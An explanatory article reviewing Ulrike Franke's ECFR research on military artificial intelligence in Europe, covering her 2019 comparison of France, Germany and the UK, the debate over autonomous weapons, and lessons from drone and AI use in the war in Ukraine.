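# Ulrike Franke and the European Council on Foreign Relations on artificial intelligence in European defence

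## Who is Ulrike Franke, and what counts as military AI?

Ulrike Franke researches European defence and new military technology, especially drones and artificial intelligence (AI). The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank on European foreign policy, has published much of this work. Franke (2019) argued in *Not smart enough*, a policy brief published that December, that European governments were studying AI's effects on their economies and societies while paying too little attention to its use by their armed forces. The paper came out just over two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when few people outside the field thought of AI as a military subject, except in connection with killer robots.

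Despite the similar name, ECFR has no connection to the European Council or any other EU institution. It opened in October 2007 and reports more than 90 staff, offices in seven European capitals and an outpost in Washington. Its Council includes serving foreign ministers, former prime ministers and EU commissioners, so its papers can reach policymakers directly. ECFR takes no collective positions, and the views in a paper are the author's alone.

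### From drones to AI

Franke came to AI through research on drones. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *The unmanned revolution*, Franke (2018) compared how the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom had brought drones into their armed forces, and asked whether the result amounted to a revolution in warfare. Franke looked for operational, doctrinal, strategic, organisational and social change, and found that the deepest change was social, in how combatants experience war.

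Contrary to what Franke had expected, the thesis also found that public debate in Germany over drones as a revolutionary technology had become so intense that it hindered both the purchase of drones and military thinking about how to use them. The American and British forces heard less talk of revolution, and it influenced them less. In the 2019 paper, Franke similarly complains that the debate on killer robots crowds out discussion of other military uses of AI.

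In the summer of 2019 Franke held a Governance of AI fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where they did some of the research for ECFR's *Not smart enough*. They later led ECFR's Technology and European Power initiative, according to the World Economic Forum's *Ulrike Franke* page. The most recent profile, *Dr Ulrike Franke*, was on the website of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, in November 2026. It lists Franke as a senior associate fellow at both RUSI and ECFR, a policy affiliate of GovAI (the research organisation that grew out of the Oxford programme) and a teacher at Sciences Po in Paris. ECFR still listed Franke as a senior policy fellow in its Paris office in April 2026, so the change to associate status is probably recent.

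### AI as an enabler

Franke concedes at the start of the paper that AI has no firm definition. People usually use the term for machines that do things that seem to require human intelligence, such as reasoning or making decisions. But each time a machine manages one of these things, people stop regarding it as proof of intelligence and pick a harder test. Franke therefore treats AI as a changing set of technologies rather than a fixed threshold. The paper is mostly about machine learning, in which a computer learns from examples how to perform a task instead of following rules written by a programmer.

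The rest of the paper builds on Franke's argument that AI is an enabler, something that improves other systems or makes them possible, rather than a standalone capability or a single weapon. Franke therefore prefers to speak of "AI-enabled" cyber defences or "AI-enabled" drones. On this view, nobody can measure a country's military AI by counting AI weapons. An air force that uses machine learning only to schedule engine repairs already has military AI, whatever its government thinks about autonomous weapons. More recently, Black (2026) takes a similar line in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, describing AI as a family of general-purpose technologies whose effect on the military balance depends on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as on the technology.

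In 2019, analysts disagreed about how large that effect would be. Franke places the strategist Frank Hoffman and Kenneth Payne at one end of the debate. Hoffman thought AI might alter even the supposedly unchanging nature of war, and Payne expected it to change the psychology of strategy. At the other end, Andrea Gilli pointed to historical precedents and to factors that would soften the change. Franke did not take a side, and observed only that everyone seemed to expect some effect.

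In the 2019 paper, Franke described the AI of the day as "narrow", meaning fit for one task, and mostly "brittle", meaning it failed when a task differed slightly from its training. This part of the paper is now out of date. General-purpose models now work as agents that pursue complex goals with minimal human supervision, according to *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP).

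### AI, autonomy and killer robots

Franke distinguishes AI from autonomy, though people often use the terms interchangeably. AI is a system's ability to work out the best course of action towards its goals, and autonomy is its freedom to pursue those goals without human direction. A program that sorts drone footage and passes the interesting parts to an analyst has AI but hardly any autonomy.

The reverse case also exists, and *Flash Wars*, an ECFR commentary that Franke wrote in late 2018, gives a likely example. Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a single-use drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. When it detects a radar's emissions, it flies into the radar and destroys it without a specific human order. Such a simple trigger needs little or no machine learning, yet the weapon has considerable freedom once it is in the air.

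The first idea tends to lead to the second, because the better a machine is at judging a complicated situation, the more its owners can leave to it.

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), informally called killer robots, are weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. They often rely on AI because they have to decide quickly and on their own. Harpy and the Patriot air defence system both fit the definition at least partly. Patriot automatically detects, tracks and shoots down incoming missiles because no human could order each interception in time. In 2019 Franke called such systems rare and confined to specific missions.

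States have discussed LAWS at the United Nations since 2013, and campaigners have pressed for a ban on more capable LAWS. Discussions on autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The UN secretary-general also published a first report on military AI in 2025.

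### The eight applications

Franke lists eight military uses of AI, and weapons appear in only one entry. The best developed use in 2019 was probably intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). Sensors collect far more than people can look at; American drones alone had recorded hundreds of thousands of hours of video. In 2017 the Pentagon joined with Google and other technology firms in Project Maven, which used machine learning to search drone footage for hostile activity. Software can also compare two photographs of the same place and mark what has changed, since a change may mean somebody has hidden a bomb there. Franke cites a US congressional research report according to which the CIA alone had 140 AI projects.

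Franke thinks logistics gets less attention than it deserves, and gives predictive maintenance as the main example. Sensors monitor an aircraft's parts, and software uses the data to estimate when each part will need replacing, so that mechanics can change it before it fails. Similar methods help supplies arrive in the right quantity at the right time.

In cyber operations, AI can find weaknesses in software faster than people can, which helps attackers exploit them and defenders fix them. Many of the experts Franke draws on expected some of the biggest changes in this area, because software has few physical limits. They thought autonomous attacks and self-replicating cyber weapons could come soon.

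Command and control means directing forces, and AI helps by combining information from many sensors into one picture that commanders can plan from. Franke covers this in a single line. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives a fuller account, in which AI merges intelligence reports, refines threat assessments and recommends what to do, cutting decision times from days to minutes. Franke's list also briefly mentions training, with war games and simulations as examples, and forecasting, without an example.

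That leaves semi-autonomous and autonomous vehicles and weapons, and swarming. Franke puts these in a class of their own.

### Faster work and new capabilities

Most military uses of AI make existing work quicker, more efficient or cheaper. People can already review drone footage and inspect engines, but AI lets fewer of them do it sooner. Franke thinks this matters, particularly for armed forces short of money, but argues that a technology is truly ground-breaking only if it gives a military new abilities or makes new tactics possible. Franke sees the clearest signs of this in autonomous vehicles and swarming.

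In 2019, most drones either followed a programmed route or had an operator steering them by remote control. Remote control needs a communications link, which helps enemy defences detect the drone. One argument for autonomous vehicles is that they need no such link and so are harder to detect. Autonomy also reduces the number of people an operation needs, the strain on those who remain, and some human error. None of these advantages requires a machine to choose whom to kill, because a force can let a vehicle act autonomously in other respects and leave targeting decisions to people.

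That last boundary depends more on policy than on engineering. In the earlier commentary for ECFR, Franke wrote that two experimental combat drones, the British Taranis and the French-led nEUROn, could detect targets autonomously. Their makers had no official plans to let them attack without human intervention, but Franke wrote that this next step would be technically easy.

Swarming means that many uncrewed systems, such as drones, boats or tanks, act independently but in coordination. It depends on AI because each machine has to react to the enemy and to all the others at once. The hope is that cheap machines can do together what none could do alone. For the military argument, Franke relies on Paul Scharre, an American political scientist. Commanders normally limit how many of their units move at once, because moving units may fire on each other by mistake. In a swarm everything moves at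 once, and the enemy finds no massed formation to outflank or pin down because the machines can scatter, regroup and attack again. Scharre expected numbers to become decisive in battle once more. Other possibilities include attacks in coordinated waves, flying minefields, and "kill webs" that tie many sensors and weapons into one network.

The distinction between efficiency and new capability is useful but not sharp. Patriot does a well-understood job faster, but it could not intercept anything without that speed, so a large enough gain in speed becomes a new capability. The evidence for swarms was also limited when Franke wrote. It consisted of expert argument, military trials and civilian displays in which drones replace fireworks and face no attack.

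### The risks

The legal and ethical objections apply mainly to autonomous weapons. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to keep harm in proportion to the military aim, and to use force only when militarily necessary. Lawyers disagree about whether an algorithm could ever make those judgements. Franke also wrote in the ECFR commentary that a machine can take in more information than a soldier, so it might make fewer mistakes and kill fewer civilians, and that it will not commit a war crime out of hatred. Some developers believed they could program the laws of war into the weapons. Franke noted that this optimism had faded.

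The ethical objection would apply even if the software worked perfectly. Ethicists argue that a machine cannot appreciate the value of a human life or what its loss means, and that letting it kill therefore violates the principles of humanity. Franke quotes the political scientist Frank Sauer, who argues that a society that owns such weapons risks "giving up the most basic values of civilisation" if killing in war no longer troubles its conscience.

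Other risks also apply to military AI outside weapons. A machine-learning system is a "black box" because it has learned its behaviour from data and nobody can fully follow its reasoning. Its mistakes are therefore harder to anticipate and spot than those of ordinary software. This is true of both a maintenance tool and a missile, although the consequences of a mistake are very different.

Biased training data is one source of such mistakes. Franke points to police facial recognition systems that misidentified a disproportionate number of people with darker skin as criminals, and to recruitment software that discriminated against women. These civilian cases show that the fault occurs, but not how often it would occur in a military system. Franke reasonably infers that commanders may field weapons with flaws they cannot see, and that an adversary who finds the flaws can exploit them.

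Speed creates political risks. In the paper for ECFR, Franke warns that the first state to use fast AI-enabled weapons could gain a significant advantage, so other states would feel they had to follow, even those that would rather not have such weapons. The commentary adds that an attack without a pilot leaves fewer clues about who sent it, which could suit armed groups as well as governments.

"Flash wars" are the most dramatic item on the list. Franke takes the idea from stock markets, where automated trading systems can react to one another and make prices collapse before any person can step in. Such flash crashes have wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars. An unexpected event could set off a similar chain reaction between two sides with autonomous weapons, most easily in cyberspace, where little slows an algorithm down. The danger is worse in war than in finance because regulators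 have installed circuit breakers that halt trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly, while battlefields have none, as Foreign Policy (2018) pointed out. Requiring a human to approve each strike would act as a circuit breaker, but it would also remove the speed that made the weapons attractive.

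## What did the 2019 paper find in France, Germany and the United Kingdom?

Franke described a "double neglect" of military AI in Europe, by governments and by researchers. European officials seemed uncomfortable with the subject unless the conversation was about killer robots. Researchers who studied military AI wrote about the United States, China and to some extent Russia, probably because they thought Europe unimportant. So there was little information on how European armed forces planned to use AI, although European companies were already building AI-enabled systems.

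The European Commission had asked every EU member state to have an AI strategy or programme in place by mid-2019. When Franke wrote, at least eight had published strategies and at least nine more were working on theirs. Of the three countries Franke studied, only France discussed defence in detail in its national strategy.

### Method and limits

For the ECFR paper, Franke used official documents, interviews, private conversations and reports on industry projects. ECFR and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation held an off-the-record workshop on military AI in Europe in September 2019, and Franke thanks the participants for their input. The foundation's London office paid for the paper. The foundation is close to the Christian Democrats, who led the German government at the time, but Germany still receives the least favourable assessment of the three countries.

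Interviews make sense for a subject on which governments publish little. But Franke doesn't say who the interviewees were or how many there were, so readers cannot check this part of the evidence. Three large countries also cannot represent the whole of Europe. Franke called the findings a snapshot but expected some of the differences to last because they seemed to have deep philosophical or cultural roots. That may be right, but the paper mostly compares documents from 2018 and 2019, a short period for judging a country's culture.

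The comparison builds on *Machine politics*, a July 2019 ECFR paper on France, Germany and Italy by Franke and Paola Sartori, then a researcher at the Italian think tank Istituto Affari Internazionali. They found that France saw AI as an opportunity and as a matter of geopolitical competition, while Germany mainly feared losing its economic position. Italy had no finished strategy yet. A draft by government-appointed experts dealt with the economy, society and the environment, and the defence ministry discussed AI separately. At the United Nations, Italy stressed human control of weapons and was interested in a political declaration on LAWS rather than a ban.

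Franke and Sartori also noticed that many European countries seemed to be having two parallel discussions. In public, people talked about arms control, while defence companies were working out how to put AI into their products.

### France: a military strategy of its own

The French government commissioned its national AI strategy from a team led by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, and published it in March 2018. The team picked four sectors in which it thought French industry could compete with the foreign giants: health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. The team included an engineer from the defence procurement agency. In early 2018 the defence ministry also announced that it would invest €100 million a year in AI research.

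In September 2019 the ministry published a 34-page strategy on military AI, the first by any European state. It gave examples of military uses and announced several new bodies to help the armed forces adopt AI. It called the United States and China "superpowers" and placed France in a "second circle" with Germany, the UK, Israel, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The ministry worried about depending on other countries, especially their private companies. Villani's team had gone further and written that France and Europe were already "cybercolonies" in many respects.

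France also took part in the UN talks on LAWS but would not support a ban. Villani's team called these weapons one of the greatest concerns about AI, but thought France could lead on regulation without preemptively giving up advanced capabilities or falling behind other states, which Franke and Sartori call a tightrope.

All this shows what France intended, and it is good evidence for Franke's narrow claim that the French state had thought about military AI and was willing to do so in public. An announced budget does not show how the ministry spent the money, or whether French forces used AI any better than their neighbours did.

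### Germany: one sentence

Germany's national strategy of November 2018 runs to 47 pages and covers almost every area that AI might affect. Its one sentence on defence leaves military research to the ministry responsible. The ministries for research, the economy and labour led the drafting and only consulted the defence and foreign ministries. That might explain the gap, but Franke thought the gap reflected Germany's general caution about military AI. The 2019 paper cites a report for NATO's parliamentary assembly, according to which the alliance's leading members in science were all investing substantially in defence-related AI, "with the possible exception of Germany".

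The German government did seem comfortable talking about the control of autonomous weapons. The foreign ministry held an international conference on the subject in March 2019 and several follow-up meetings.

In October 2019, the army's office for developing new concepts unexpectedly published a position paper on AI in the land forces. The office proposed work in four areas: improving existing systems, for example with image recognition for ISR; new weapons, of which it mentioned only small drones; managing personnel and equipment; and training. Franke welcomed the paper because it looked beyond weapons, even though it opened with a fictional scenario about autonomous drones and AI-enabled weapons. However, the army could only suggest measures, whereas the French ministry had announced its own.

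One of the army paper's authors told Franke privately that the defence ministry "was not particularly pleased" about its publication. The remark fits the rest of the evidence, but it comes from one unnamed person with a stake in the paper, and Franke does not report the ministry's view.

Dahlmann and Dickow, who wanted strict limits on LAWS, wrote *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019) for the Berlin think tank Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP). Their findings support Franke's general picture. They too found that the general public hardly discussed the military implications of AI. Germany's defence ministry had not mentioned military robotics in its 2016 white paper, and the country had no working definition of LAWS although it was negotiating about them.

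### The United Kingdom: many documents, no strategy

The UK had no single national AI strategy and no military one. An industrial policy paper of April 2018 dealt with research, business and data ethics. The same month, a House of Lords committee published a 183-page report that discussed autonomous weapons but no other military use of AI. The committee admitted that it had not looked at the subject in depth.

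The committee's main complaint was that the British government counted a weapon as autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any conceivable weapon meets that standard, so the government could develop what other countries would call LAWS and still say that it had none. (Franke reports that experts call the definition "too broad", but the objection they describe is that it is too narrow.) The committee asked the government to align its definition with the one used elsewhere, and the government refused.

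The defence ministry was more active than these papers suggest. Its 2018 survey of global trends listed AI first among 16 strategic challenges, and its in-house think tank published a concept note on how people and machines could work together. In answer to a freedom of information request, the ministry disclosed a training programme with the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI) and work on software that analyses data for decision-makers. The ministry's research laboratory had opened an AI Lab in 2018 and was studying autonomous systems. But few politicians or members of the public took notice, which Franke puts down partly to Brexit and changes of leadership. There was also no overall strategy, so the purpose of this work was unclear.

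Franke placed the UK between France and Germany, and added that the defence industries of all three were developing AI-enabled systems whatever their governments said. The UK had Taranis, whose development seemed to have stalled, and Tempest, a fighter aircraft planned for 2035. France had nEUROn, which ranked as the most autonomous of 283 systems in one database, and ARTEMIS, a platform for processing large amounts of military data. The evidence is weaker for Germany, which appears on Franke's list only as a partner in FCAS, the fighter project it shares with France and Spain.

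### What the opinion polls can show

Franke suggests that the French strategy's upbeat tone matches public opinion, since 73 percent of French people had a positive or very positive view of AI. In Germany, 69 percent expected AI to destroy a "massive number of jobs", and 74 percent worried that the human element would be lost when machines make decisions. The ECFR paper links to the polling firm IFOP for the French figure and to BVDW, an association of digital businesses, for the German ones.

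The French poll measured people's overall opinion of AI and the German one measured particular fears, so these numbers don't show that the French liked AI more than the Germans did. The same person could easily approve of AI and expect it to eliminate jobs. The figures Franke gives also aren't about the armed forces.

Sauer's *In banning autonomous weapons, Europe must take the lead* cites a more relevant YouGov survey from 2018, in which 71 percent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI. Even this result doesn't measure views on AI in maintenance or intelligence analysis, and Germans could consistently reject autonomous weapons while accepting these other uses. Dahlmann and Dickow warn that polls on LAWS often use leading questions and reflect whatever the media are debating at the time.

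### Does the debate on killer robots crowd out the rest?

Franke puts this argument most directly in *Europe needs a plan for AI in the military realm*, an article for the Security Times that ECFR also published. In Germany, the foreign ministry had taken the lead and treated military AI primarily as something to limit. Experts followed, and most worked on arms control. That left few people asking what AI could do for the German armed forces, or what they would need in order to use it. Franke accepts that LAWS raise serious problems and that the UN is right to discuss them, but thinks it "counterproductive" to let valid concerns about one kind of weapon push other uses of AI aside, especially since the most important changes may be ones nobody has predicted.

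Germany clearly had a lively debate about LAWS and very little debate about other military uses of AI. It is less certain that the LAWS debate caused this neglect. France also discussed LAWS at the UN, yet it wrote a military AI strategy. According to ECFR's commentary *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, Germany's public, media and politicians all struggle to discuss defence rationally. If so, Germany might have said little about military AI even without the LAWS debate. The best support for Franke's view is their earlier finding that a heated German debate about drones held back both purchases and military thinking, though drones are a different technology.

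Franke thought LAWS were important. In the 2018 ECFR commentary on flash wars, they complained that EU countries had no common position on regulating these weapons. Austria led a group that wanted a full ban, while France and Germany proposed a compromise. Franke wanted Europe to lead by example and encourage a public debate, since the ethical questions concern all of society. They also asked that the EU's planned defence research money fund social science and public information.

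#### The case for arms control first

Frank Sauer, the political scientist whom Franke quotes on the ethics of LAWS, argued for regulation in *Artificial Intelligence in the Armed Forces* (2018), a working paper for Germany's Federal Academy for Security Policy (BAKS). Sauer begins with the uses that Franke says people neglect. He says AI can help the German armed forces with logistics, maintenance, command and spotting crises early, and he objects to none of these uses.

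Sauer is worried about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). In the BAKS paper, he calls for a German directive under which software may select a target but a person must approve the attack. Defences against incoming shells and missiles would be exempt if they stayed fixed in place, for instance on a ship or in a camp, fired only at objects, behaved very predictably, and operated where they were unlikely to harm civilians. Sauer also argues that Germany should push harder for a binding international ban, which its governing parties had promised in their coalition agreements of 2013 and 2018.

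Sauer fears the same arms race as Franke. He thinks the matter is urgent because autonomy is mostly software, so once one state adopted autonomous weapons, others could follow very quickly. Nobody could tell how autonomous a weapon was by looking at it. On this reasoning, Europe cannot put off the question of limits until it has decided what else it wants from AI.

The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) took a similar view. Its members were engineers, lawyers, political scientists and former military personnel, and the German foreign ministry funded it, as Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018) reports. In a statement to the 2019 UN talks, the panel compared two weapons that both select and attack targets on their own. One shoots down incoming munitions, and the other also fires back at their launch site. Technically the two do the same thing, but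 before the second one fires, somebody has to know who is near the enemy launcher and judge whether an attack would be lawful. The panel therefore wanted states to agree on minimum requirements for human control instead of arguing over the definition of autonomy. It called inaction "not a viable option".

#### How far the two sides disagree

Franke and Sauer disagree less than her criticism of the German debate suggests. Franke wants red lines on LAWS, and Sauer accepts most other military uses of AI. iPRAW argued that new technology can improve human control by giving operators more frequent updates and more chances to step in. Sauer, a leading supporter of arms control, later joined a commission on the responsible use of technology in FCAS, a major weapons project, according to ICRC's *Frank Sauer* profile.

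Franke was also partly unfair to the German researchers. The 2019 paper said that no report had considered whether AI could give the German armed forces new capabilities, and it singled out the SWP research paper by Dahlmann and Dickow, which Franke wrongly lists as an iPRAW report. Dahlmann and Dickow do describe military advantages. They mention savings in personnel and freedom from communications links, as Franke does, and add that one person could supervise a whole swarm. They conclude that the problems outweigh these advantages. The criticism is fair in that they did not examine what Germany should buy or develop.

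A more serious disagreement concerns where the problem of control begins. Franke treats LAWS as one extreme use among many. Dahlmann and Dickow argue that the line between LAWS and other uses is blurred, because software that filters information for a commander already shapes the decision. An officer who approves a strike after seeing only what the software has picked out may have little control over it. Searching drone footage, one of Franke's main examples of a neglected use, can involve this kind of filtering. Europe would therefore have to discuss human control even if it followed Franke's advice and talked more about intelligence analysis.

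The two sides also differ on how firm the limits should be. Sauer wants a binding treaty. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), he argued again that the risks of unrestricted autonomy outweigh its military benefits, though he conceded that those benefits are hard to give up. Franke's 2019 paper calls for red lines but does not say where to draw them or whether they should be legally binding.

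### Why disagreement could damage joint defence projects

Besides the quality of the debate, Franke was worried about joint defence, in which the EU had begun to invest a great deal of effort. Partners with opposite views on AI might find it hard to build things together. Franke's clearest example is FCAS, which will combine a crewed fighter with swarms of autonomous drones. If France wanted to develop the AI further, possibly as far as LAWS, and Germany did not, the project "could soon run into problems". Franke does not explain how, but the partners have to agree on what the drones may do without a human order, and that affects the software, the communications and the way pilots use the aircraft.

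Franke had the same concern about two EU programmes, Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO) and the European Defence Fund (EDF). Member states run defence projects together under PESCO, and the EDF pays for joint research and development. The EU had set aside up to 8 percent of the EDF's 2021–2027 budget for disruptive defence technologies, so governments would have to decide together which uses of AI to support.

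They had already argued about this, as Dahlmann and Dickow describe. At the European Parliament's request, the first draft of the fund's rules excluded autonomous weapons. After the member states gave their views, the draft of November 2018 excluded only weapons that break existing international law. By March 2019 negotiators had agreed to exclude lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes against people, though Parliament and the member states still had to approve the text. The episode supports Franke's warning because it exposed the split between member states, but it also shows that they could compromise on one of the hardest questions.

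### What Franke recommended

Franke's model was the EU's civilian AI policy, in which the Commission coordinates national strategies and "ethical AI" is the guiding principle. Franke proposed that the Commission do the same for military AI, in these steps:

1. The Commission drafts a coordinating strategy for military AI.
2. It names areas in which joint work would be particularly useful. Franke's example is sharing systems to train algorithms.
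3. It sets red lines, for instance on developing and using LAWS.
4. It asks member states to respond with their own ideas and approaches.

Franke hoped that governments would then use one another's expertise and gradually bring their positions closer. The proposal is modest, since it asks countries to explain themselves but not to adopt a common policy. Shared training systems are a sensible place to start. Dahlmann and Dickow point out that machine learning needs large amounts of suitable data, which armed forces, unlike civilian companies, cannot simply collect from the internet.

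The civilian model had a weakness, however. Franke and Sartori had noted that several countries published their AI strategies before the EU's plan came out, which may have reduced its influence. France was already ahead of the Commission on military AI as well. Villani's team had also written that defence was hard to deal with directly at European level, although it thought involving Germany would be useful. Franke's plan therefore depended on France, which had thought most about military AI and perhaps least needed the Commission's guidance. The UK left the EU in January 2020, weeks after the paper came out, so a Commission strategy would have covered only two of the three countries Franke had studied.

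## What lessons did Franke draw from the war in Ukraine?

Franke published three texts with ECFR on technology in the war in Ukraine. *Drones in Ukraine and beyond*, from August 2023, is a short explainer. *Star tech enterprise*, a policy brief Franke wrote with a co-author the same year, also covers AI, cyber operations and space. *Drones in Ukraine*, from about the start of 2025, gives four lessons for the West.

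Franke's advice seems to have changed. In 2023 they told European governments to buy many more cheap drones, but in the last text they warned against stockpiling them.

### A war with more drones than any before it

Franke disagreed with the many commentators who called the war in Ukraine the first drone war, since armed forces had already used drones in Vietnam, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Nagorno-Karabakh. But the number of drones used was new. ECFR's explainer cites a RUSI estimate that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month. Air defences largely kept crewed aircraft out of the sky, so both sides relied on uncrewed ones.

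Many of Ukraine's drones, possibly most, were civilian models, and the Chinese company DJI made the majority of these. Civilian drones have little protection against jamming and rarely last long, but they are cheap. According to ECFR's policy brief, a small DJI drone costs up to about €2,000, while a single artillery shell can cost more than twice that, so a drone that helps gunners aim pays for itself if it saves one shell.

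According to the explainer, drones are easy targets but hard to fight. Most fly low and slowly, and one hit often destroys them. But the defender needs the right equipment in the right place at the right time, and should not spend much more on stopping a drone than the drone is worth. Defenders can shoot a drone down or jam the signal between it and its pilot.

### How Ukraine used AI

The brief's section on software-defined warfare comes closest to Franke's 2019 argument that AI is an enabler. Franke and her co-author found that software, often AI-enabled, improved equipment Ukraine already had, for example by automating a drone's take-off and landing. They found no single AI weapon that stood out.

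Targeting is their most important example. Software searches sensor data for possible targets and alerts a person, who confirms or rejects each one. The system then automatically sends confirmed targets to Ukraine's battle management software. According to ECFR's brief, this cut the time from detecting a target to destroying it to just over 30 seconds. Russian artillery working with Orlan-10 surveillance drones needed at least three minutes.

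Both figures look like best cases. The brief does not report how many strikes were that fast, or how often the software picked out the wrong thing. The shorter time also leaves the person only seconds to decide, which makes it more pressing to ask, as Dahlmann and Dickow do, how much control such an officer really has.

Other companies' software helped Ukraine analyse information. Programs from the American firm Primer transcribed, translated and analysed Russian communications. Helsing, a European developer of military AI, worked with Ukrainian forces on satellite images. Scale AI used machine learning to find out where attacks had happened and how much damage they had done. Ukraine's defence ministry used Clearview's facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers and notify their families.

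The evidence on AI in the war is weaker than the evidence on drones. Firms disclosed few details, partly to protect Ukrainian operations, and they had an interest in impressing future customers. Alex Karp, the head of the data company Palantir, said the company was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine", but the brief does not independently confirm this. Franke and her co-author found no clear evidence that Russia used much advanced AI in decision-making, and reports of AI on its Lancet loitering munition were hard to verify.

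Jamming has since given both sides a strong reason to put more AI on the drone itself. A pilot chooses a target, and software guides the drone through the last stretch of flight if the signal fails. Kostiuk and co-authors (2026) examined four years of wartime technology for the French institute Ifri. According to the summary on PubAffairs Bruxelles, drones went through eight phases, from simple reconnaissance tools to "partially AI-coordinated" weapons, and set off an arms race in electronic warfare. This supports Franke's view of AI as an aid to human operators, but a drone that completes an attack without a signal has more autonomy than most of the drones she described in 2019.

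Cyber operations mattered less than many people had expected. The brief counts at least 470 documented cyberattacks on Ukraine in a year, but finds they had little effect on the fighting. Russian air strikes did far more damage to infrastructure. The experts Franke drew on in 2019 thought AI would bring some of its biggest changes in cyberspace, but there was little sign of this in the first 18 months of the war.

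### Private companies, and the trouble with Starlink

The brief draws four lessons for Europe: private companies have become very important in war; new technology lets individuals take part; quantity still matters; and how well armed forces integrate a technology matters more than the technology itself.

Franke and her co-author write most about technology companies. Amazon helped Ukraine move about 10 petabytes of data to the cloud, partly on suitcase-sized storage units, so that Russia could not destroy records such as land registries. Microsoft valued its own support in 2022 and 2023 at $400 million. SpaceX's Starlink satellites provided internet access to the armed forces, the government and the public, through more than 30,000 terminals delivered in the first 15 months. Franke and her co-author doubt that any state could have offered the same service.

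Starlink was also the clearest example of the danger. In early 2023 SpaceX said it had limited the Ukrainian military's use of the network because it had never meant the service for offensive operations. In July The New York Times reported that Ukrainian forces had sometimes changed their plans because of Elon Musk's decisions about where and when Starlink worked. In October 2022 Musk had also asked the Pentagon to pay for the service, although, according to SpaceX's figures, allied countries had paid for about 85 percent of the terminals and 30 percent of the connection costs. He later withdrew the request.

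Other firms had the opposite problem. DJI suspended its business in both Russia and Ukraine, and both armies went on flying its drones.

Franke and her co-author want European governments to work more with companies while reducing their dependence on them. They recommend that armed forces include commercial equipment, and sometimes the companies themselves, in military exercises. One company representative told them that work that took six weeks with Ukraine would have taken "months or years" elsewhere. Franke and her co-author don't think peacetime procurement should be that fast, but they want Europe to be able to reach wartime speed when it has to. A platform like Brave1, which Ukraine set up in April 2023 to bring the state and innovators together, might help.

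They propose to limit the dependence with clear rules for the military use of commercial products, and with contracts that do not leave national security to "the whims of CEOs". They also want European alternatives, such as the planned merger of the satellite companies Eutelsat and OneWeb, because American firms might not take Europe's side in every future war.

The last of these proposals is probably the most important. A contract can oblige a company to keep its service running, but a government has little time to go to court in the middle of an offensive, particularly if the company is based abroad. A second supplier gives it an alternative. The wider concern has lasted, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the war as showing how private technology firms are reshaping states' control over military power.

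### Volunteers, integration and numbers

Ukrainians reported Russian troop movements through apps and Telegram chatbots. Aerorozvidka, a volunteer unit of drone enthusiasts, built its own eight-rotor drone and helped ambush the Russian column heading for Kyiv in 2022. People abroad raised money for drones and Starlink terminals. Franke and her co-author think this involvement is mostly good, but warn that it can deepen polarisation, give opponents something to exploit, or put pressure on diplomats. They suggest that governments direct volunteers towards cyber defence, so that fewer launch attacks on their own initiative.

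They also suggest that European states might collect information from civilians, as Ukraine does. They do not mention that, under the laws of war, civilians who report enemy positions may lose their protection from attack while doing so.

As an example of integration, the brief describes how Ukrainian forces fired American HIMARS rockets at Russian radars and command posts, opening gaps in the air defences that Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2 armed drones then flew through. Starlink let units share what their drones saw in real time. None of these systems would have achieved as much alone, so the brief recommends that armed forces plan from the start how a new weapon will work with the rest.

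One lesson was that European forces needed weapons in larger quantities. At times Ukraine fired more artillery rounds in a month than all European manufacturers could make in a year. The German armed forces had six types of drone and fewer than 100 of each. Europe was also developing a large drone that, by one calculation, would cost €200 million per aircraft. Franke and her co-author recommended buying more cheap systems that a force can accept losing, and making plans to increase production.

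### Why 100,000 quadcopters might have been a mistake

In ECFR's later article, Franke imagines that European countries had followed this advice in the obvious way and bought some 100,000 quadcopters in 2023. Franke admits that this seemed sensible at the time, but thinks the drones would very likely have been "largely useless" by the time the article was written.

Each side adapts quickly. A new drone works until the enemy finds a way to jam it or shoot it down, and then its makers have to change it. The TB2 was so important in the first weeks of the war that it inspired a popular song, but by 2024 it no longer mattered much, largely because of air defences. Civilian quadcopters are even easier to jam.

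At the brief's price of up to €2,000 each, the 100,000 quadcopters would have cost no more than about €200 million, or roughly the price of one of Europe's planned large drones. At the rate at which Ukraine was losing drones in 2023, they would have lasted ten months. In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine could make up to four million drones a year. At that pace its factories would need about nine days to build 100,000. (Zelensky was describing capacity, so actual deliveries may have been lower.)

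The wasted money would therefore have been a fairly small problem. The greater danger would have been governments believing they were ready for a drone war. Franke's example is hypothetical, and some of the quadcopters would surely still have been useful for training, but the TB2's decline makes her general point believable.

A 2023 paper published by the Eastern Europe Studies Centre, which shares whole sentences with the ECFR brief, called for "less shallow arsenals", which sounds like advice to stockpile. This is consistent with Franke's advice against stockpiling drones if quantity means how many drones a country can make each month and how quickly it can change the design, rather than how many it has in storage. Franke wants European industry to be able to scale up production when necessary and to build drones from interchangeable parts, so that a manufacturer could, for instance, replace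 a jammed radio without redesigning the whole aircraft. Franke still calls refilling Europe's depleted arsenals urgent, but thinks drones need a different approach.

The article does not explain how to pay for this capacity in peacetime. Companies will not keep large production lines open without orders, so governments would have to buy some drones regularly and accept that many will become outdated. They would also need enough drones in stock to fight while production increased.

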